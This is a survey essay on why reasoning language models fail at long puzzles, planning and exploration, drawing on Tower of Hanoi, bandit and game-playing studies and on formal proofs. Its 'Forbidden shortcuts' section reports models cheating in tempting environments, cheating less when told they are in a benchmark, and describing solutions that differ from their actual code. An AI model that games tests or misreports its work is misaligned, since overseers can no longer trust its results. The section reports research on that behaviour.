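Models that are reliable on small graphs often fail on large ones, and the same happens with puzzles that require a long sequence of moves. The best-known case is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs, A, B and C, and a stack of discs on A with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to C one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

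The usual solution is recursive. To move n discs, move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to C, then move the n − 1 on top of it. With three discs:

- Move the top two to B: small to C, medium to B, small to B.
- Move the large disc to C.
- Move the other two on top of it: small to A, medium to C, small to C.

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs take 2^n − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three discs, 255 for eight, 1,023 for ten and just over a million for twenty.

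The correct first move is to put the smallest disc on C if the number of discs is odd and on B if it is even. After that, the solver doesn't need to search. It moves the smallest disc every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns in between makes the only legal move with another disc. A long solution therefore mostly tests how carefully the solver keeps track of the discs and whose turn it is to move.

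### The Apple experiments

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a widely reported paper from Apple, used this puzzle and three others to find where reasoning models fail. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and compared DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason at length. They also tested o3-mini. The models had no tools, and Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

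| Puzzle | Task | Approximate size at which accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another peg | 8 discs (255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | Make two rows of counters change places by sliding and jumping | 4 counters a side (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
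| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 30 blocks |

The results differed across three ranges of difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the hardest ones. On easy puzzles, Claude's written reasoning often contained the right solution early, followed by many wrong ones. On medium puzzles, the right solution tended to come late.

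The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the size where their accuracy collapsed, although they were mostly well below their output limits. This effect was strongest in o3-mini. Petty and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with artificial grammars, where some models had switched to guessing.

Shojaee and colleagues also put an algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, and accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. They conclude that the models have trouble carrying out steps as well as finding them. This is a fair conclusion for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm was the recursive rule. It is much less convincing for Checkers Jumping, where the algorithm was a search that tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

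As with multiplication, accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict, so the error rate or the method must have changed with size. Claude solved nearly all the five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves. If "nearly all" means 99%, the same error rate per move would give 92% accuracy on eight discs. Claude sometimes failed within the first 50 moves on twelve discs, even though it had made more than 100 correct moves on ten.

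### Objections to the experiments

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the design of the experiments. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disc solution takes some 41,000 tokens and a thirteen-disc solution takes 82,000, which is over the limit. Some models stopped partway through a list and wrote that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. An automatic grader cannot distinguish stopping early from being unable to solve the puzzle.

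The output limit may explain failures on the largest puzzles, but the full list of moves for eight discs takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models misjudge how much space they have. This explanation does not fit the errors very well, because a model that was only saving space would leave a correct but unfinished list, and on eight discs the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with complete solutions in one answer, and the models never reached the output limit.

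Lawsen's objection to River Crossing is more damaging. The boat in the larger puzzles held three people, which is too few to solve any puzzle with six or more pairs, so the models scored zero on impossible puzzles. In November 2025 Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper, removing these puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve discs. They explain that six pairs need a boat for four, which "fundamentally changes the problem structure". This understates the flaw, but they are right that the models they tested had already failed with three pairs.

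Blocks World had a smaller flaw. The prompt asked for a solution with the fewest possible moves, but the grader accepted any valid solution, which is much easier to find. The models may have spent effort on a harder problem than they needed to solve.

Lawsen also objects to giving credit only for full lists of moves. When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, several models nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran few trials. So the models could express the rule in code, but they could have recalled the program, which is a standard textbook exercise, and writing it does not show that they can follow the rule for hundreds of moves. Having the model write a program is the better choice for someone who just wants the answer, but Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know how reliable the written reasoning is, so excluding code made sense.

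In the revision, the researchers also tested whether random sampling explained the failures. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. The researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always chose the most probable token. It then solved none of the eight-disc puzzles, compared with 18.2% under ordinary sampling, so randomness was not the main cause.

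### Reruns in smaller stages

Splitting the solution into stages did not prevent failure, which suggests that long answers were not the problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns began to struggle at four discs, mostly because they moved discs back and forth without breaking any rules.

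The River Crossing results were very different once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, the size at which the models' accuracy had collapsed in the Apple experiments. It even solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four. It did worst with five pairs and a three-person boat.

The number of moves is a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings but no search. Two pairs cross together and one pair rows back, so each round trip gets one more pair across and no actor is ever separated from their agent. With five pairs and a boat for three, two pairs can't cross together, and very few sequences work.

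In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) separated execution from planning by putting the best strategy in the prompt. They compared having the model write the whole solution in one answer with requesting each move separately and showing the model only the current position. Separate requests generally worked better, which suggests that the earlier text in a single answer hurt the model's performance.

When o4-mini was asked for one Tower of Hanoi move at a time, its error rate was at most 8% at any step, for puzzles of up to twelve discs. That is far too high for thousands of moves, but taking a majority vote over several attempts can reduce it. If errors are independent, a vote of three attempts, each with an 8% error rate, is wrong 1.8% of the time, and more votes lower the rate further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that used small steps and voting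 to complete more than a million moves without a mistake.

Voting does not help when a model keeps making the same mistake. On Checkers Jumping with twelve or more counters a side, o4-mini got most moves right but was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. If a model gives the same wrong move 60% of the time, a majority vote among three samples is wrong 65% of the time. Different models failed at largely different positions, so those positions are probably not hard in themselves.

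Asking for eight moves at once improved accuracy on the hardest moves, perhaps because a wrong move causes a visible problem soon after. Pushkin and Abbé therefore used single moves where repeated attempts agreed and longer stretches where they didn't. With this method, o4-mini solved puzzles with up to 13 counters a side, which take 195 moves, while the single-move method failed beyond 11. When GPT-5.2 got the first move in a stretch right, it usually got the rest right too, so its errors were not independent, although the simple formula for accumulating errors assumes they are.

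### Which conclusions survive

The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi was real for models of early 2025. It happened far below the output limit and persisted when Gemini worked in stages. Reasoning also declined near the collapse, but the cause is unclear. A model might have abandoned the puzzle, switched to guessing or begun to abbreviate. The River Crossing result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the three-pair puzzle within months.

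Other results contradict the claim that reasoning models face a fundamental limit. On Checkers Jumping, the models in the Apple experiments collapsed at about four counters a side, but o4-mini reached 13 when it had a good strategy and a better way of dividing the work. The newest models can also carry out far longer procedures in one answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 tracked 1,000 room swaps in writing, about as many steps as a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires. The prompt gave them every swap, but the alternating rule makes the Tower of Hanoi's moves easy to work out, so these models could probably solve ten discs too.

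Newer models still collapse on some deep problems. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, Sol failed on deep circuits when it had no tools, but for a different reason than models fail on the Tower of Hanoi. The prompt gave Sol all the earlier terms of the circuit and asked only for the next one, so its own mistakes could not accumulate. To find that term, however, Sol had to cancel the effects of the known terms from the data, which takes more work as the number of terms grows, whereas move 200 in the Tower of Hanoi takes no more calculation than move 2.

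None of these results is good evidence of a shortcut. A model that makes an illegal move around move 45 may have followed the right rule but lost track of the discs.

### Losing track or choosing badly

The 8-puzzle helps separate these two kinds of failure. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one gap, and the solver slides them into order. In a November 2025 experiment, four models attempted it without code. They often made illegal moves because they had lost track of where the tiles were. Feedback helped some models solve puzzles, though often by long, indirect routes.

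The researchers then gave the models the legal moves at each turn, but none of them solved a single puzzle. They went in loops or chose moves that brought them no closer to the goal. A greedy strategy of always sliding a tile towards its place also gets stuck, because the solver often has to disturb tiles already in the right position. These failures are better evidence of weak lookahead than the Tower of Hanoi results.

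In other grid puzzles, a model may have trouble reading the board. In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on six kinds of puzzle drawn with text characters, such as joining numbered islands with bridges or drawing a single closed loop. GPT-5 mini solved 24% of the hard puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 10% and Gemini 3 Flash 9%. No model solved any of the loop puzzles above the easy level.

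To find out which mistakes matter, the researchers classified the errors in 750 pieces of written reasoning. They then inserted typical errors into partly completed correct solutions and let a model continue. Committing early to a wrong path and breaking a rule each lowered accuracy by about 11 points on two kinds of puzzle, although rule-breaking appeared in only 2% to 7% of the original reasoning. Repeating earlier reasoning was very common but did no measurable harm. Counting the errors in a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out why it failed.

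Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is extracting the constraints from the grid, not reasoning about them. Accuracy on hard bridge puzzles rose by 10% when a tool reported how many bridges each island still needed and which islands were connected. Showing the model the current grid lowered accuracy. Giving every row the same number of tokens also helped on most puzzles, but prompts to plan and backtrack did not.

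This only partly supports their conclusion. No model had solved more than 44% of the hard bridge puzzles unaided, so a gain of that size leaves many failures unexplained. The tool also did some of the reasoning, because working out which islands are connected is a graph search.

### Adding steps of the same kind

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses*, studied what goes wrong when a task needs more reasoning hops but no new skill. They gave four small open models seven tasks, including multiplication and counting objects, and let them write out their steps. Accuracy fell as the number of hops grew, and one or two kinds of error accounted for most of the fall. In one task, the model had to follow a list of people's actions and work out whether the number of changes was odd or even. With 50 actions, 78.6% of the errors came from recalling the wrong name,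 which means the model had mostly lost track of where it was, like the code model that Rahmani studied.

The researchers traced these errors to particular attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Some heads made the wrong token more likely while others made the right one more likely, and turning off a single head often restored the correct answer. So the network often had the information it needed when it made the mistake.

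An automatic method for choosing which heads to turn off, and when, raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy by 6.8 points. When the researchers gave the method the exact location of the errors, accuracy rose from 41.7% to 61.3%. The second result shows how much improvement is possible in principle, but nobody knows where the errors are when using a model on a new problem.

### Brute force where insight would do

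Some problems have a structure that makes most of the computation unnecessary. Suppose 100 players enter a knockout tournament and a solver has to work out how many matches it takes to find a winner. The solver can add up the rounds, 50 + 25 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1, allowing for players who sit out when the number is odd. Or the solver can notice that each match eliminates one player and 99 players must be eliminated, so it takes 99 matches.

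*Creativity or Brute Force?*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, used 478 brainteasers from the website Braingle to test how often models solve problems through insight rather than brute force. Models found the insight for some difficult problems but used brute force on others even though a more efficient solution existed. Larger models relied on brute force less, and the wording of the prompt also made a difference. On the hardest problems, hints that supplied the missing insight improved the results.

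Brute force is not a shortcut, because an exhaustive search reaches the right answer by a valid method. It fails when the search becomes too large to finish. Both faults produce a model that does well on small problems and badly on large ones, so they can look alike in test results. Restating the stories as mathematical problems brought only modest gains, so the wording was probably not the main obstacle.

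### Forbidden shortcuts

Most of these puzzle experiments gave the models no tools, so the models could not cheat by running a program. When a forbidden method is available, a model may use it, which is closer to reward hacking than to the shortcuts in the puzzles. How often this happens may depend on whether the model has been told that it is in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports on this for Goodhart Labs, which is building a benchmark of such behaviour.

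In one environment designed to tempt models into cheating, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%.

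At first peralice thought many of Fable 5.2's flagged runs were grading errors, because the model's descriptions of its solutions looked honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had described, and the difference mattered. On a separate programming task with known scoring flaws, Fable also tailored its solution to the test cases. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

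## Looking ahead and choosing a strategy, compared with people

A solver can finish the Tower of Hanoi by following a simple rule, without looking ahead. In a game against an opponent, a move that looks strong may lose to a good reply, so a player has to consider possible replies before choosing. Skilled players search further ahead than beginners, and psychologists have estimated how far people search in some games.

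In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how language models and people plan in four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty cell of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. Chess and Go appear often in training text, so a model might play them partly from memory. Four-in-a-row is less common online, and van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) had already modelled how people play it.

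The researchers had 27 language models play one another, four games per pair. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 took part, but the analysis covers only the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and several versions of Qwen3. Those 14 models produced 9,696 reasoning traces. All of the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### From written reasoning to a search tree

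GPT-5 read each trace and listed every move that the player had considered, with the opponent's possible replies under the move they answered. Suppose a player considers the cell in row 2, column 4, thinks of two replies to it, and also considers row 0, column 3, without looking further. The search tree is:

```
current board
├── own move (2,4)
│   ├── reply (1,3)
│   └── reply (2,2)
└── own move (0,3)
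```

This tree has a breadth of two, because the player considered two moves, and a depth of two, because it looked as far as the opponent's reply. To check the method, a person transcribed 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same depth as the person's for 98.6% of the traces and was identical for 75%. When the trees differed, they typically differed by a single move.

The players looked 1.78 moves ahead on average, counting each side's moves separately. The shallowest player averaged 1.00 and the deepest 3.48. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, with experts searching deeper.

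The two figures come from different methods, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can't observe a person's search tree, so they estimate the human figure by fitting a mathematical model to people's moves. The figure for language models counts only moves that the trace names explicitly, so a language model that wrote "this blocks both ends of their line" would have looked ahead without adding anything to its tree. The gap is large enough that people probably search deeper, but its size is uncertain.

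Players that considered more first moves won more games. Once the researchers accounted for this breadth, searching deeper made no detectable difference. But that result is based on 14 players, and those that searched more widely also tended to search deeper, so the data can't clearly separate the two effects. The clearest evidence that search helps comes from GPT-OSS-120B, which played in the tournament at two effort settings. At the higher setting, the same network built larger search trees and won more often.

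### Predicting the move from the tree

To test whether players use the future moves they write out, the researchers compared two mathematical models that predict a player's move from its search tree. Both start with a score, h(s), for a position s, which counts each side's unblocked lines of two, three and four pieces and gives credit for pieces near the centre. The researchers fitted the weights in this score to each player's moves.

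The full-tree model assumes that each side picks the move that is best for itself:

- V(s) = h(s) if the tree goes no further than s
- V(s) = the largest V(s′) if it is the player's turn
- V(s) = the smallest V(s′) if it is the opponent's turn

Here s′ is each position directly after s in the tree. The myopic model leaves out everything after the player's own move, so the position s₁ right after the first candidate move has value V(s₁) = h(s₁), and so on for the others. Both models then give each move a probability proportional to e^V.

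In this example, the two models favour different moves:

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the listed replies | Full-tree value | Myopic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 and −2 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The myopic model ranks A higher because A looks better at first, but the full-tree model ranks B higher because it accounts for the opponent's strong reply to A.

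The myopic model predicted moves better than the full-tree model for all 13 players with enough data. On turns where only one model predicted the move correctly, it was the myopic model 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The researchers also tried a mixture of the two, with an adjustable weight on the deeper positions, and the best weight was close to zero for every player. In the earlier study of people, the model that searched the tree predicted moves better than the myopic one.

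Chen and colleagues conclude that language models generate deep lookahead but fail to act on it. Their check with a more general scoring formula slightly weakens this conclusion. The myopic model still fit best, but the optimal weight on deeper positions was zero for only ten of the 13 players. It was between 0.21 and 0.44 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B.

The comparison also puts the full-tree model at a disadvantage because the trees are lopsided. The 140 hand-transcribed traces contained 800 candidate moves but only 186 replies, so the model often compares a move that the opponent has answered with moves that the opponent hasn't answered yet. If a player examines its favourite move most closely, the full-tree model lowers the score of the move that the player is about to make. The scoring formula allows for whose turn it is, but that probably doesn't remove all of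 the bias.

The myopic model includes some lookahead because its score counts unblocked lines of three, which threaten to win on the next turn. Players that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often.

### Deleting the deeper analysis

The researchers ran a more direct test on three players by removing parts of their reasoning to see whether the move changed. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph of reasoning with the moves it discussed and how far ahead they were. The researchers then deleted some paragraphs and had the player choose again without any new reasoning.

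| Paragraphs deleted | Share of moves that changed, for each player |
|---|---|
| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the largest rejected branch | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| As in the first row, but keeping paragraphs that mention only the player's own next move | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that mention only the opponent's reply | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

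Deleting only the final decision changed at most 2.1% of moves. Deleting the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice, so the written reasoning does matter. Restoring the shallow paragraphs reversed almost all of these changes, so the deeper paragraphs could account for very few of them.

But the shallow paragraphs can include verdicts such as "this move looks strong", which the player may have reached through deeper analysis. Deleting that analysis would then have no effect, because its conclusion would remain in the shallow paragraphs. So the experiment shows only that a player doesn't need to reread its deeper analysis, which may still have been useful when the player wrote it. A better test would be to cut the trace before the verdict and let the player write the rest many times, as Macar and colleagues did with other decisions.

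If the players do ignore deeper moves, this may be sensible. Chen and colleagues suggest that the positions a model predicts could become less reliable with each move, so relying on them would do more harm than good. Models that lost track of the tiles in the 8-puzzle had this problem. A general inability to look ahead is a less likely explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 and o3 could search many steps ahead in proofs. Unlike a proof search, which ends when it reaches the goal, a search in a game ends in positions that the player still has to evaluate and compare.

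### Which strategies models use

Looking ahead is one of many strategies. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) compiled 28 "cognitive elements" from psychology research and looked for them in the reasoning of models and people. They divide the elements into four groups, which they illustrate with the example of a child building a LEGO spaceship.

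| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | Not believing both that a wing is stable and that it will collapse |
| Control over one's own thinking | Deciding whether to plan first or build by trial and error |
| Ways of organising knowledge | Dividing the ship into body, wings and cockpit |
| Operations | Going back to an earlier step when a wing fails |

The first version of the paper, which appeared in November 2025, used 171,485 traces from 17 models and 54 recordings of people thinking aloud, according to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*. The latest version uses about 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 from people.

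In the first version, models used a fairly wide range of elements on well-defined problems like school mathematics. On dilemmas and other open-ended problems, they fell back on forward chaining, reasoning step by step from the known facts. Successful solutions to those problems more often had a nested structure or worked backwards from the goal. The Decoder reports that these patterns were far more common in people.

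With a larger human sample, Li and colleagues now find that people also use fewer elements on ill-defined problems, so the narrowing is not unique to models. But as problems become less well defined, the amount that people and models monitor their own thinking still changes in opposite directions, and models do less of it than people on ill-defined problems.

Models most often start building a solution before they have worked out what the problem involves. When models or people reason successfully, they first identify the relevant features and constraints.

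A checkerboard problem from the first version shows the difference. A person solved it with a short argument about the colours of the squares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than 7,000 tokens, listing coordinates and switching between hypotheses before reaching an abstract argument. The best-known problem of this kind asks whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard with two opposite corners missing. They can't, because each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour. Someone who starts by placing dominoes may never find this argument.

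When people make mistakes, their reasoning becomes less coherent and they comment more on their own uncertainty. Models' reasoning stays highly coherent even when it is wrong, so readers have fewer signs of an error.

### How far to trust the labels

The researchers labelled the 192,000 traces automatically because labelling them by hand is impractical. These labels describe what a passage looks like, so a sentence such as "let me verify this" looks like verification even if the check accomplishes nothing. Earlier tests of open reasoning models found that many written steps had little effect on the answer, so finding an element in a trace doesn't establish that the model used it.

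The recordings may also exaggerate the difference in self-monitoring. A person who thinks aloud for a researcher has a reason to explain what they are doing and how sure they are. A reasoning model learned to write text that leads to correct answers, which it can do without commenting on its confidence.

The sample of 1,346 human traces is no longer small, but it covers only 30 problems, with about 45 traces for each. Those problems are of several types, so a conclusion about how people handle dilemmas, for example, is based on only a few dilemmas.

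The most useful experiment tested whether models can use a better structure when given one. The researchers turned the common structure of successful traces into instructions. For a dilemma, they instructed the model to identify the conflicting positions, list possible ways to resolve the conflict, and then work out what follows from each. The instructions made the strongest models more accurate, with a gain of 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 on ill-structured problems. Weaker models became less accurate. In the first version's tests, two small models lost up to 70% of their accuracy on some well-structured tasks.

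Li and colleagues conclude that capable models have abilities they don't use unless prompted. That is plausible, but a dilemma has no single right answer, so the score depends on what the grader considers a good answer. A grader may prefer a response that sets out positions, options and consequences even if its reasoning is no better.

Working forwards, though not itself a shortcut, is inefficient on some problems, such as star-shaped graphs, where working backwards is much easier. Researchers have paid little attention to the choice of direction. Li and colleagues surveyed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 46% examined the order of steps, but only 9% examined backward reasoning.

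### Measuring how focused the reasoning is

A program can check each claim in a trace if the problem has exact rules. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, used such checks to measure how directly a model reaches a solution. They drew a graph of the claims in a trace, with an arrow from each claim to any claim that follows from it.

Berdoz and colleagues demonstrated it on Tents, a puzzle in which each tree on a grid needs a tent beside it. Numbers at the edge give the number of tents in each row and column, and tents cannot touch. In their example, a tree stands in the corner at row 4, column 1, so its tent must be at (3,1) or (4,2). The number for column 2 is 0, which rules out (4,2), so the tent is at (3,1). In the graph, arrows lead from the tree's position and the number for column 2, through "no tent at (4,2)", to "tent at (3,1)".

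To calculate what they call reasoning-flow efficiency, the researchers start with an equal amount of flow at every claim that has no premises. The flow follows the arrows and divides equally wherever they branch. H is the entropy of the total flow through the claims, which is higher when the flow is spread more evenly. The efficiency is

η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the trace and |C*| is the number needed to state the solution. Suppose a trace contains 100 claims and the solution needs ten. If the flow is spread evenly over all 100, the efficiency is 0. If it is as concentrated as an even spread over 50 claims, the efficiency is 0.30, and for ten claims it is 1.

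Qwen3 235B solved the same Tents puzzle twice, with efficiencies of 0.059 and 0.362. Counting correct answers or tokens would not distinguish the two attempts, since both were correct and efficiency had almost no correlation with length (−0.05). Longer traces mostly contained more checking relative to the reasoning that led to the solution. Efficiency was somewhat higher when more of the claims were correct (a correlation of 0.33) and when the first mistake came later (0.28).

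The measure is still rough. Language models extracted the claims and the links between them, and 75.5% of the 200 inferences that the researchers checked by hand were fully correct. Low efficiency is better evidence of wandering than of a shortcut, and it is not always a fault, because careful checking also spreads the flow.

The researchers also tested accuracy on 21 kinds of grid puzzle, and the models solved few of the hardest puzzles even when they wrote more. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% at the easiest level to 5.7% at the hardest. Kimi K2 wrote about 61,000 tokens per puzzle at the hardest level, three times as many as GPT-5, and solved 1.0%.

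### How bad a greedy agent can be

An agent is a model that acts in steps and sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) that step-by-step reasoning makes agents greedy, much as InstructGPT was when it chose valid proof steps that did not lead to the conclusion. They prove that a greedy agent can perform arbitrarily badly.

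In their proof, the agent gives every available action a score for how good it looks now, and takes the highest. A two-step example is enough:

```
        ┌── a (score 0.9) ──> the next step pays 0
start ──┤
        └── b (score 0.6) ──> the next step pays 100
```

The agent takes a and ends up with nothing, although b would have led to 100. Replacing 100 with any larger number, such as a million, changes none of the scores, so the agent still takes a, and there is no limit to how much it can lose.

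Keeping several partial plans does not solve the problem. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the best-scoring ones, such as eight, so if nine useless actions score higher than the good one, it discards the good one at the first step. An agent that looks ahead to the next reward would choose b, but it can still miss rewards beyond the steps it considers. In an episode of H steps, an agent that adds up the rewards of only the next k steps can miss at least ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards of the maximum size, where the brackets mean rounding down. For example, an agent that looks four steps ahead in a 21-step episode could miss four of them.

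The proofs are sound, but they apply to language models only if the models score actions by immediate appeal. If the score accurately predicted total future reward, always taking the highest-scoring action would be the best strategy. A model can also write about the consequences of an action before choosing it. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether models behave like the agent in the proofs.

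In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues had models (Llama 3.1 8B by default) answer questions by following links through a database, and identified first steps that looked good but led to poor results. An agent that scored one step at a time chose these steps 55.6% of the time. The figure was 71.9% with beam search, 23.6% with a short lookahead and 17.8% with FLARE, the researchers' own method, which simulates several possible futures before each step. When they forced the right first step, all the strategies they compared did equally well, so the first choice explains most of the difference. But they had instructed the one-step agent to pick the action with the best immediate score, so the experiment is a good comparison of search methods but poor evidence about how a reasoning model chooses steps without that instruction.

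On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a standard agent that alternates between reasoning and acting succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. But a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it acts reached 77.4% without explicit search. This is evidence against the claim that long tasks require a separate planning procedure.

### Naming the best button and pressing another

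The best evidence of greedy choice in agents comes from a simpler task. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemma 2 models choose from a row of buttons that give random rewards. Some buttons have higher average rewards, and the model has 50 presses to collect as much as it can. Researchers call this a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A greedy player keeps pressing the best button it has found, even though an untried one might be better.

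A standard solution is the upper confidence bound, or UCB, algorithm. It adds a bonus to each button's average reward, and the bonus is larger for buttons the player has tried less often. In a common version, the value of a button is

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the total number of presses so far and n is the number for that button. Suppose that after 20 presses, the red button has paid 0.6 on average over 15 presses, and blue has paid 0.4 on its only press. Red's value is 0.6 + 0.63 = 1.23 and blue's is 0.4 + 2.45 = 2.85, so the algorithm presses blue. A button that the player has never pressed comes before either of them.

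The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter Gemma to write out this algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. In its reasoning, the model identified the button with the highest value 87% of the time. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of these cases it made the greedy choice, meaning the button with the highest value among those already tried, although the paper's introduction gives this figure as 64%. So in most of these errors, the algorithm gave the highest value to a new button, but the model pressed one it had already tried.

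This gap is easier to interpret than the one in four-in-a-row, where the researchers had to infer which parts of the reasoning a player was using. Here, the model had instructions to follow a calculation, usually got it right, and then did something else.

When the models chose their own strategy, they also stopped exploring early, rarely trying a new button after the first ten presses. With ten buttons, the two larger models tried about 6.5 on average, and the smallest tried four. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter of the buttons. When one button appeared many times in the model's history, the smallest model pressed it again 96% of the time, even if the rewards were poor. The largest model did this 14% of the time.

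A player with few presses left can do well by playing greedily and staying with a good button. With 20 buttons, the two larger models lost less reward over 50 presses than the UCB algorithm did. Schmied and colleagues call this an artefact of the short game, and UCB would probably overtake the models in a longer one.

The simplest remedy, having the agent try every button once at the start, worked best and brought the largest model almost level with UCB. The model could choose well among options it had information about, but its main weakness was failing to collect that information. Fine-tuning the smallest model with reinforcement learning increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 percentage points, and a bonus for trying new buttons during training helped further. Training the smallest model on examples of the UCB algorithm brought its results close to UCB's.

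These are small models from 2024. Schmied and colleagues expect the findings to hold for larger ones but did not test any.

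## What the failures mean for relying on language models

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, as Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. Yet the strongest models still make mistakes on questions most people find easy, and some of those mistakes come from shortcuts.

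A system that searches for a proof needs only one correct attempt and a way to recognise it. An occasional shortcut matters much more when someone asks a model a question, because they usually get a single, unchecked answer.

### How an unreliable model can produce a correct proof

Writing out a long chain of reasoning gives a model a chance to find its own mistakes. von Recum and colleagues gave models chains of thought that contained an error and asked them to identify the first wrong step. On multi-step arithmetic, GPT-4 found it 44.0% of the time and o3 91.0%. On descriptions of objects changing places, the figures were 62.3% and 92.0%. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help models correct themselves. When the researchers paraphrased a model's reasoning, which removed many of these expressions, accuracy fell. But paraphrasing also made the reasoning shorter, so the loss of these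 expressions may not fully explain the drop.

Repeated attempts help if there is a way to identify a correct one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 1% of its attempts, independently each time. Over 300 attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. But on average 297 of the 300 solutions are wrong, and a majority vote would probably choose one of those. Lean, the proof-checking language, can identify a correct solution because it rejects any proof with a step that doesn't follow, though a model may still use a shortcut to guess which result to aim for. Models don't always need many attempts. Quanta Magazine reports that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in one attempt in May 2026.

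A checker also makes very long work possible. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company translated the roughly 15,000-page proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Without a checker, even one error per million lines would have left about 43 errors.

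Lean does not check whether the theorem is the one people wanted, so the risk is the same as with a mistranslated logic grid. Douglas and colleagues therefore compared the definitions in the Yang–Mills proof with the standard ones. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed.

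Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs further tests before readers can rely on it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Three papers without Lean code have since turned out to contain a sign error. Lean would catch this kind of mistake, but nobody has yet systematically run the further tests on the papers with code.

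### What an average score hides

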